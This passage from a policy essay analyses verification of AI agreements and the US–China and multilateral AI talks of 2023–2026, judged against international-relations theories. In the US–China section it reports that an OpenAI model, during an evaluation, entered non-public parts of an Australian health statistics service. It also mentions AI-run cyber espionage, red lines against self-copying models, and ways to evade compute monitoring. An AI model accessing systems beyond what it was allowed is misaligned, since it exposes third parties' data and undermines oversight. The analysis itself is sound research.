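| Security features in chips | Chips keep protected records of what they run | Models and code, if the chip's maker or a spy has planted a weakness | Thoroughly vetted designs, and chipmakers willing to adopt them |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have examined copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Models and training data, if a device leaks | The taps, a method of analysis, and small computing clusters that both sides can guard |
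| Power meters and other sensors | Meters estimate the total work done, and trusted chips repeat samples of the declared work | The samples, and details of how the site operates | Suitable sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and tests for faked samples |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Company secrets, if the channel is too broad | Evidence that staff would dare to report |
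| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Whatever staff let slip | Evidence that inspectors could spot practised liars |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | Whatever the spies find | Proof that third parties could check |

Each layer involves this trade-off. The taps and chip records would reveal the most about cheating, but they also sit closest to the models. Power meters reveal much less, and a cheat might hide a training run among ordinary workloads. Whistleblowers need no new technology, but few will come forward under a government that harshly punishes disloyalty. This weakness is probably greater in China than in the United States. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspection is also riskier for a closed state with government-controlled facilities than for an open one with civilian sites.

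Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expected that cheats could get around the chip and sensor layers until researchers had made substantial progress. Work since then has produced more designs than tested equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would record a computing cluster's traffic for both sides to check later. It leaves open how they would decide whether the recorded work was allowed. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses a less intrusive method, which checks an owner's declarations against the electric current the chips draw.

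*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection of data centres as "currently deployable" and compares it with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which keeps accounts of nuclear material and supplements its visits with cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. Inspections take a lot of labour and cannot show what happens between visits. The strictest audits, which involve short-notice visits and destroying sample chips to look for tampering, are not yet feasible.

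The agency's example is also relevant to who should inspect. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would report only whether a state had complied. Such a body would be a tempting target for spies if it had access to the best American and Chinese models, and each government would have to believe that it was not working for the other.

Export policy may give inspectors some practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video inspections and live remote tours, directed by an auditor, to confirm that restricted chips are where their buyers say they are. The same methods could later detect violations of an AI safety agreement, though governments would still have to decide how to respond.

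Hidden chips may be the hardest part of the problem. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of the compute smuggled into China through 2025 differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, many times what a leading training run uses. American intelligence agencies may know more than outside researchers, but they would need to know much more to rule out a secret run.

Growth in compute makes this worse, a problem that *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) links to verifying restraint. If the world's total compute doubled every nine months, it would grow sixteenfold in three years. A state that then hid 5% of the total would have four-fifths as much compute as the whole world has now. Inspectors who missed the same share of chips every year would miss more computing power each time, so an agreement with a fixed cap would need better inspections over time to stay equally safe.

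Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same chips, much as extra warheads let each missile strike more targets after SALT I. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how states might verify limits on research itself, and acknowledges that such work could also help those trying to evade the limits.

### What a rival could check in December 2026

The five steps of constraint differ greatly in how much checking they need. Declared principles, the first step, need none because they require no action that a rival could observe.

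At the second step, a government that receives notice of an incident can often confirm it, for instance by reproducing the fault in a public model. It cannot tell whether a rival's silence means nothing went wrong. This is tolerable because staying silent gives a state little military advantage.

Limits on particular uses, the third step, vary most in how easily they can be checked. To confirm that only humans can launch nuclear weapons, foreign inspectors would need access to command systems, which are among a state's most secret. Xi and Biden's pledge can't be verified without exposing more than either state would accept, so if it holds, it is because neither side wants to break it. A ban on cyberattacks is closer to the kind of rule that Vaynman and Volpe prefer, since governments can sometimes detect violations afterwards. But Anthropic could expose the 2025 spying campaign because the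 attackers were using its service. If they had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no AI company would have been monitoring them.

The fourth step, testing open to others, is already possible without the rival's permission when the rival publishes its model weights. American testers at CAISI can download Chinese open-weight models and examine them in private, which is the closest AI equivalent to counting a rival's battleships from the shore. Chinese testers have a harder time with the leading American models, because the developers keep the weights private and can see how outsiders use the models. Neither side can confirm that the other has shown its strongest model, and the leading American laboratories have stronger models they have not released. For the two countries to test each other's unreleased models, they would need secure facilities that both governments trust, and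 those do not exist.

How well governments can verify limits on development, the fifth step, depends on what the agreement limits. Satellites can see the construction of very large data centres, and power connections and chip purchases leave further traces. Governments could therefore use the means they already have to begin verifying a freeze on new sites above a certain size, though they would miss chips spread over many small sites. Nobody can yet verify a cap on what existing data centres train, because the same chips may serve customers one day and train a new model the next. Inspectors and interviews could raise the risk of getting caught, but a government that feared a decisive secret training run would also want the taps or chip records, and engineers have not yet built versions that both sides would accept.

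## AI talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China lets the other inspect its AI laboratories, so each can only make promises that are safe to sign without inspection. They have made a few such promises since 2023. Both say that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and since September 2026 they have planned to warn each other when an AI system causes a serious incident.

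### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping put AI on the official agenda at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023. They agreed only that their governments should talk about the risks of advanced AI, although newspapers had reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of armed drones and the control of nuclear weapons.

The United States and China held a day of talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the White House and the State Department met a Chinese team led by the foreign ministry official in charge of North America, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting more as diplomacy than as a technical exchange. American officials had said in advance that their technology controls were not up for negotiation. Afterwards, Washington reported that it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and Beijing reported that it had protested against American restrictions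 on Chinese AI. The two governments issued no joint statement.

On the day of the Geneva meeting, Biden announced steep new tariffs on Chinese electric cars and chips. In July China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Officials spoke that summer of a second round of AI talks, but it never took place.

Biden and Xi got further at their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024. Both governments published the same commitment that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both said they should develop military AI prudently. This was the first limit on a use of AI that the two countries had accepted together, which puts it on the third step of the scale. The United States had already made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022, so it gave up nothing, and China had shown no sign of wanting the option it gave up.

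The pledge also does not keep AI out of early warning or planning. An AI system that warns a president of incoming missiles and recommends a response within minutes could shape the decision almost completely, even though a human would still give the order.

### Beijing, May 2026

The official AI dialogue then lapsed until Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The two governments had already suspended their harshest trade measures under the autumn 2025 truce. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) that the two countries would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". They also agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, as Chow (2026) notes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

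Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who led the American side on AI, said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that the discussion was possible because the United States was "in the lead". According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he also said he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. The plan was to write American practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world".

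Bessent's statement is a clear example of balance-of-power reasoning, but it raises a puzzle for realists. By relative-gains logic, the leader has the most to lose from a limit, so it should be the more reluctant party. Bessent probably had no limit in mind. A leader can discuss testing methods and common procedures with little risk, especially if they are its own.

Bessent spoke a month after Anthropic announced the hacking abilities of its Mythos Preview model. He expected similar jumps from Google and OpenAI, and the Treasury was already helping large American banks repair their software. The new models gave both governments reasons to talk, though probably different ones. American officials worried about criminals and foreign spies getting hold of such tools, while Chinese officials also had to worry about the United States using them.

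Former American officials interviewed by Chow valued the talks as a source of information on China's progress and weak points. This gives Washington a reason to attend, but Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspections suggests it also gives Beijing a reason to say little. Chinese academics were more hopeful. Fudan University (2026) judged that the Beijing meeting had moved AI into "a more pragmatic framework" and that long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

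### New York and Washington, September 2026

The next round took place at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan on 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent described a channel for communication, not a treaty. He wanted relations between the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency".

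Greer said the talks left out export controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. With chips excluded, the talks could produce only small promises. Li called the discussions "not bad". The Chinese state news agency's summary listed AI among the subjects without mentioning the American proposal.

Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that a spokesman for China's commerce ministry described the meeting as a first AI dialogue, held within the regular trade consultations. The ministry apparently did not count the earlier talks in Geneva. The change of officials also matters, because the Geneva delegations came from foreign policy and security departments, whereas the officials now discussing AI incidents also negotiate soybeans and tariffs. They can reach their leaders quickly, but they are not the people who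 would have to recognise a runaway model.

Before he met Xi on 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that the Department of Justice was a sufficient guardrail, according to *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would reject any global mechanism to control the technology, and that month he had called fears about AI a hoax. In China's account of the White House talks, Xi urged the two countries to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI" and said that AI must stay under human control, while Trump said that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

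The agreement, published on 25 and 26 September, is three sentences long in each government's version. It creates a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side, which differ in small ways that later became important.

| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
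| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" (SI), the White House's name for all AI, which it said both sides had agreed to use | AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Subjects | Risks and benefits; Bessent later added testing before release and human judgment | Risks and benefits |
| Trump's position | Leave AI "exactly where it is" | More dialogue and cooperation |
| Which incidents require a warning | Not defined | Not defined |

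The two governments also agreed to work on a memorandum about crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthrough. It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms might make the two leaders' good relations more durable. This would help because a dialogue that depends on their friendship may end when either leaves office.

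### An alert without a threshold

Within hours, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noticed the main gap, which was that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what a warning would contain. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent was still saying that the governments were setting up the channel.

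An accident in June 2026 shows how hard the line is to draw. OpenAI said that during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models had entered non-public parts of a statistics service belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the service had been Chinese, the September agreement would not have made clear whether American officials should report the accident.

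Christopher LaRoche warns in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. A badly defined channel could even make this mistake more likely. Suppose Chinese engineers find an American model inside a power company's network, and before hearing from Washington, their government puts the chance of an accident at 30% and of an attack at 70%. It believes Washington would send a warning after 90% of accidents and falsely claim an accident in 30% of attacks.

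Suppose the Chinese government sees a 30% chance that an AI incident is an American accident rather than an attack. It expects American officials to send a warning after 90% of accidents and a false warning after 30% of attacks. A warning then raises the chance of an accident to 56%, because 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.21) = 0.56, which is helpful but far from proof. Silence lowers the chance to 6%, because 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.49) = 0.06. Now suppose American officials have a stricter idea of what is serious and report only half of such accidents. If the Chinese government knew this, it would put the chance of an accident at 23% after silence. If it still expected warnings after 90% of accidents, it would be almost sure of an attack. Before there was a channel, silence would not have changed its estimate.

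Washington and Moscow took years to solve the same problem. They opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, but did not agree in writing until 1971 on what each had to report, such as an accidental nuclear detonation or unidentified objects detected by its missile warning systems. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina.

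Some people close to the Chinese side see the gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article by 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, reported that Chinese negotiators had run short of time in September and meant to settle details in November. It proposed that the two governments first agree on what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen to a government that failed to do so. Consequences for failing to report would go well beyond the channel Bessent had described, because they would make reporting an obligation rather than a courtesy.

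The article also called for AI to be discussed in a wider setting, with full Chinese participation and input from more countries. It quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thought his state could build trust and rules with China while the federal government moved slowly. An account of this kind may reflect official thinking or may be testing reactions to it, so the article's list is not a Chinese negotiating position. But the list is the most specific public proposal for the channel from either side.

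### Shenzhen and the missing November session

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first session would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. The reply is consistent with the trade officials being in charge.

Bessent described the agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of the technology. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's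 report of the same speech, mentions the new dialogue, the shared risks and the misunderstandings it should prevent, but omits model testing, human judgment and the alert channel. EconoTimes likewise found none of Bessent's specific topics in China's public summary of the September agreement. Beijing may have accepted these topics privately, but it has not committed itself to them before its own public.

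Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they discussed Iran, farm exports and trade as well as technology. The American rule on remote access to chips was three days old, and China had already threatened countermeasures. According to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026), Trump warned that regulating AI could hold back innovation, while Xi called for safety cooperation and human control of AI.

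The following day Bessent announced that the leaders had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports three versions of it, all in Bessent's words: humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

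These are different rules. Warships carry guns that can shoot down incoming missiles without a human decision for each shot. The first version would seem to forbid these guns, unless switching them on counts as human involvement. The third would allow them, along with drones that choose their own targets, as long as a person had ordered the operation. It would probably also allow a cyber campaign run almost entirely by AI agents, like the one Anthropic disclosed in 2025. Under the loosest reading, neither side would have to change what it does, because the Pentagon has required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force since 2012.

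The evidence from the Chinese side is thin. The Reuters story that AsiaOne republished relies on Bessent's account and cites no Chinese text. Euronews attributes to Xi the position that the technology should remain under human control, but that principle covers all AI and includes no rule about military operations. At Lima, by contrast, the two governments published the same sentence. Until Beijing publishes something similar about Shenzhen, the older and narrower Lima pledge is the firmer of the two.

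There is no public sign that the AI dialogue itself met in November. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date. A week later, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the session as due that month. In it, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri wanted the governments to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. Officials could say that the leaders' hour of talks in Shenzhen met the deadline, but it cannot have settled the definitions the dialogue needs.

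As of 5 December, the next opportunity to discuss AI is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026. They will have to divide their attention between AI and trade, because the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and the planned tariff cuts are unfinished.

### What scientists have agreed without their governments

Unofficial talks have gone much further on paper than official ones. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, brought together Western researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell with Chinese colleagues including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University. At their second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying or improving itself without explicit human approval, or helping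 anyone build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, they asked governments to prepare together for AI emergencies and to develop ways of verifying each other's safety claims. They met again in Shanghai in July 2025.

Governments that adopted the red lines would be accepting limits on development, the highest step on the scale. Scientists can easily agree to the red lines because doing so doesn't give up any state's capability, and the organisers chose people who already took the danger seriously. The statements are therefore poor evidence of what the two governments would sign. They do show that American and Chinese experts can describe the danger in the same words, and that Beijing tolerates prominent Chinese scientists doing so in public.

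The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian firm Cohere had met Chinese AI experts in Geneva twice in 2023, with the knowledge of officials in several governments.

Unofficial talks have sometimes contributed to treaties. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought Western and Soviet scientists together to discuss nuclear weapons. Historians credit them with helping to persuade Soviet officials that missile defences could destabilise deterrence, an idea behind the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. In AI, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University had run a dialogue on AI and security for five years before the Lima pledge. Nobody can show how much this dialogue contributed to the pledge. But the pledge was a short sentence expressing an idea familiar to specialists on both sides, and unofficial talks are good at producing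 ideas of that kind.

The scientists' influence on the present talks is harder to see. 玉渊谭天 consulted a leading participant in the unofficial dialogues and found people in the field more hopeful than a few months earlier. The missing November session suggests that the governments need a common vocabulary less than they need officials with the authority and time to use it.

### China's talks with Britain and France

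China's relations with Britain and France offer a rough test of whether rivalry is holding back talks between the United States and China. Neither country competes with China for the lead in AI or could use a Chinese concession to become dominant. If fear of relative losses were the main obstacle, one would expect China to have agreed to more with them than with the United States.

China has not agreed to much more with France or Britain. When Xi visited Paris in May 2024, China and France published a joint declaration on AI and its governance. The declaration supports safe and trustworthy AI and international cooperation, and it belongs on the first step. China and Britain began a government dialogue on AI in 2025, which reaches the second step at most. Neither relationship has produced an equivalent of the Lima pledge or Chinese consent for foreign testers to examine an unreleased model.

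This is hard to explain with a simple balance-of-power theory, but the comparison is limited because France and Britain have less to offer China than the United States does. France has one notable developer, Mistral, and Britain's best-known laboratory belongs to Google. An agreement between China and France to limit development would restrict China but not the United States, so China has no reason to want one, however much it trusts France. The United States and China can offer each other the most, but they also have the most to fear from each other.

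Britain and the United States show how far governments can cooperate when that fear is absent. In April 2024 their AI safety institutes agreed to test models together. By December 2026 the British institute was running attack tests on OpenAI's strongest models with the safeguards switched off. This is the fourth step, reached by allies that also share intelligence.

### The outcomes on the five-step scale

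| Meeting | What the two governments accepted | Step | Capability given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | To hold talks on AI risk | 1 | None |
| Geneva, May 2024 | One exchange of views | 2, in its weakest form | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | 3 | Almost none |
| Beijing, May 2026 | New talks and a planned safety protocol | 1 | None |
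| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | 2 | None until the channel has rules, then a little |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations, on Bessent's account | 3 | Little, unless the rule also covers individual weapons and cyberattacks |

Bessent's proposal to compare methods of testing models before release also belongs on the second step. It does not reach the fourth, because each government would still test its own models and tell the other about its methods. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

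The incident channel is the only item that could one day put a participating government at a disadvantage. A government that reported a serious failure would reveal to its rival that its laboratories had built a model able to cause it. The Washington agreement is therefore more significant than its three-sentence length suggests, provided that someone writes the rules.

### How the predictions have fared

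Balance-of-power realists predicted that rivals would make pledges that required little of them and accept no binding limits, and the outcome of every meeting has fit that prediction. Because every theory allows for such pledges, the reasons officials gave are more persuasive evidence. In May Bessent said that the United States could talk because it was ahead. In November he said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both sides had picked the subject of that understanding because it would not constrain the AI race.

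The theory explains the timing of the talks less well. The United States was also well ahead in compute in 2024, but the dialogue stopped after one day. A lead may make Washington willing to talk, but it does not explain why the talks started, stopped and started again.

Security-dilemma theorists can explain more of this record. They expected rivals to begin with measures that are easy to recognise as harmless, and human control of nuclear weapons and notice of incidents would fit that description. They also expected talks to stall after hostile moves and recover after reassurance. In 2024 the tariffs and the Taiwan arms sales preceded a long silence, and the trade truce of 2025 preceded the revival. The events of November 2026 fit less well. Washington tightened its chip rules, Beijing threatened to retaliate, and the leaders met as planned three days later. The missing session would support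 the theory if it was a quiet Chinese response, but busy schedules would explain it equally well.

The theory's larger difficulty is that restraint requires leaders who believe AI could harm the state that builds it, and this condition may not hold. Xi talks about human control, and the Chinese article on the November agenda mentions models that escape or run out of control. Trump calls such fears a hoax, and Bessent says he worries mostly about attackers using Chinese models. A government that fears only its rival's AI has little reason to slow its own, however useful its "red telephone" may be. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether two governments that feared their own AI would restrain themselves.

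AI talks between the United States and China are now a fair test of security-dilemma theory. An incident channel with agreed thresholds would bind both sides, be plainly defensive and reveal little. If the two governments still have not defined an incident by late 2027, given how fast models are improving, security-dilemma theorists should count that as a serious failure of their prediction.

Hegemonic stability theorists expected China to refuse safety rules that Washington had written alone and to ask for an equal role in drafting them. Bessent wanted to write American practices into the rules and export them. Beijing left his topics out of its public summaries and kept the word "AI" where the White House claimed that both sides had adopted "super intelligence". The demand for full Chinese participation appeared within about a week of the September agreement. These events support the prediction,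 although a state that merely disliked taking instructions would have behaved the same way.

The theory fits the United States less neatly, because it requires a leader that wants to lead and American intentions were unclear. In September 2026, the Treasury secretary was building a channel for talks with China and planning to spread American standards, while the president told the United Nations that he would reject any global mechanism. China could reasonably wonder which position represented American policy.

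## AI summits and United Nations talks since 2018

Multilateral talks test hegemonic stability theory better than talks between Washington and Beijing do, because most of the states that attend could follow a leader, whereas neither Washington nor Beijing will follow the other. Since 2023 the United States has gone from wanting to lead to mostly refusing, while its share of the world's compute has grown. If a leader's capacity alone produces shared rules, the rules should have become stronger since then, but if its willingness matters too, they should have weakened when American policy changed.

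### Who signed which texts

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the first shared principles on AI in May 2019. Its members and six other countries agreed, among other things, that AI systems should be safe throughout their life cycle and that the people who run them should be accountable. Donald Trump's first administration backed the text. China, which is not an OECD member, did not join, but a month later it accepted principles drawn from the OECD text at the G20, a group of large economies.

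Two series of summits began in 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea started the first, on military AI, known as REAIM, for "Responsible AI in the Military Domain". Britain started the second, the AI summits, at Bletchley Park in November.

| Date | Text or decision | United States | China | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | OECD AI Principles | Yes | No | 1 |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles | Yes | Yes | 1 |
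| February 2023 | Call to Action on military AI, The Hague | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/265 | Yes, as leader | Yes, as co-sponsor | 1 |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration and ministerial statement | Yes | No | 1, with plans for 2 |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution 78/311 | Yes, as co-sponsor | Yes, as leader | 1 |
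| September 2024 | Blueprint for Action on military AI, Seoul | Yes | No | 1 |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | No | Yes | 1 |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote | Adopted without a vote | 2, in its weakest form |
| February 2026 | Pathways to Action on military AI, A Coruña | No | No | 1 |
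| February 2026 | General Assembly vote appointing the panel | Against | For | 2, in its weakest form |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| July 2026 | Founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization | No | Yes | 1 |

No government had to give up any AI capability to sign. The UN panel is on the second step because it pools scientific evidence, but no state has to disclose anything about its own models.

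China signed at The Hague, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* wrongly describes China as missing from both of the earlier military summits. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counts 57 signatories at The Hague, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia.

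### Six joint signatures

The two powers endorsed six of these texts together. The New Delhi Declaration shows how little such agreement can mean. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, including Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, but "safety" and "risk" never appear. At Bletchley, governments had warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described a week with much investment but few binding commitments, which disappointed those who had hoped that middle powers would gain a say.

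The two General Assembly resolutions of 2024 look more like cooperation. The United States led the first, which called for "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) lists China as a co-sponsor. China led the second, on helping developing countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and Bloomberg (2024) reports that the United States co-sponsored it.

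The United States and China could each support the other's text because neither text addressed their rivalry. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) excludes military AI. It calls for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", so Washington need not transfer anything. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, used the resolution's adoption to attack a new American rule on investment in Chinese AI, but he also thanked the United States for its positive role. All three realist theories can explain this behaviour, so it is not evidence for one over the others.

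### What American leadership produced

The Biden administration prepared for the Bletchley summit by accepting burdens at home. Two days before the summit, the president ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. Explaining cooperation by a state's willingness requires this kind of evidence from before the cooperation took place.

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. On the summit's second day, a smaller group, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies how they fail. The American institute became part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

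In Seoul the following May, leaders of ten countries and the European Union backed cooperation among such institutes. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union promised to work out, before the next summit, thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Agreed thresholds could have become the basis for limits on development, the fifth step, but the ministers did not promise to stop anyone from crossing them. China attended the ministers' session but did not sign.

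The United States chaired the first meeting of the network of institutes, held in San Francisco in November 2024. The other members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Three members had already run a trial joint test on an open model from Meta and found that small differences in method could change the results.

The United States chaired the network, but Britain spent more, with an economy about an eighth the size. Britain had put an initial £100 million into the team that became its institute, while Congress gave the American institute $10 million for 2024. This is contrary to the pattern that Olson and Zeckhauser described in alliances, where larger members pay a disproportionate share.

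The United States was also writing rules for military AI. By November 2023, 45 countries had signed up to its ten measures, including many American allies but not China, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. In September 2024 the United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty about human rights that exempts national security, but it has not ratified the treaty.

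A willing leader helped bring allies to the fourth step, testing open to others, and brought many more states to agree on principles. China stayed out of the parts that its rival led, apart from the General Assembly resolution, and no states agreed to limit development.

### The network after Washington lost interest

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025. Three weeks later, at the Paris summit, Vice President J. D. Vance told delegates that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". About sixty countries, including China, signed the final statement. The United States and Britain refused, and Britain complained that the text was too vague on global governance and national security. The statement did not include the thresholds promised in Seoul. France was partly responsible, since it had planned a summit about investment as much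 as danger.

Both institutes changed their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February and focused more on crime and national security. In June the Commerce Department turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented as relief from regulation. CAISI kept its role in testing models. Washington had founded the institute partly to help write shared standards, but now wanted it to oppose some of them and guard American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

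In 2025 the network's nine members other than the United States ran two more joint tests, with Singapore playing a leading part. One tested how well safeguards work in different languages, and the other tested how AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, handle fraud, cyberattacks and sensitive information. That December the members, still including the United States, dropped "safety" from the network's name and called it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator.

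The network's continued work after its founder lost interest is the best evidence in the multilateral record for Keohane's claim that existing arrangements outlast the power that created them. The members already knew each other's methods, so another round of tests took little extra effort. Kindleberger would have expected the network to collapse, or at least stop working.

The network survived partly because it requires little of its members. They compare ways of measuring models and do not decide what developers may release. They also cannot test the strongest closed models unless the companies agree, and most of those companies are American. Britain still gets access, as it did when it tested OpenAI's models in December 2026, but through its own agreements with the developers. Nobody knows whether companies would keep giving Britain access if an American government told them to stop.

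### Power held while support fell

In March 2024 the United States led the General Assembly to its first resolution on AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against appointing the members of the Assembly's new scientific panel, according to the United Nations record. Another 117 states voted in favour, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American compute did not shrink in those 23 months, so the early version of hegemonic stability theory, which predicts leadership from capacity, cannot explain the reversal.

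Balance-of-power realists could object that another kind of power did change, because the gap in test scores between American and Chinese models nearly closed over these years. DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of Trump's inauguration, and many American officials saw it as a sign that China was catching up. Realists could argue that a leading state has less reason to accept rules when it believes its rival is close behind.

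The objection has some force, but the American lead, measured in months, did not collapse in early 2025. A shrinking lead also does not explain why the new government refused texts that would not have slowed any American laboratory.

American decisions in February 2026 show what the government was objecting to:

- It declined to support the 2026 edition of the international safety report that grew out of Bletchley, as Franklin (2026) notes. Yoshua Bengio led the scientists who wrote it.
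- On 5 February it stayed out of the text on military AI at A Coruña in Spain.
- On 12 February it voted against the UN panel's members.
- By 21 February it had endorsed the New Delhi Declaration.

The balance of power did not change during the month, yet Washington accepted the text that promoted wider use of AI through voluntary initiatives and refused those that dealt with danger or gave an international body a role. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* likewise finds the United States open to voluntary coordination and opposed to any authority above the state. Willingness to cooperate therefore has to be a separate condition from the balance of power, and it depends on the subject as much as on the president.

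### China's bid to write the rules

China had begun its own bid before Washington withdrew. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. It affirmed every country's equal right to develop AI, called for risk-based testing and human control, and supported a UN body to govern the technology. It also opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to cut supply chains. This last objection was aimed at American chip controls, which Washington had tightened the day before the announcement.

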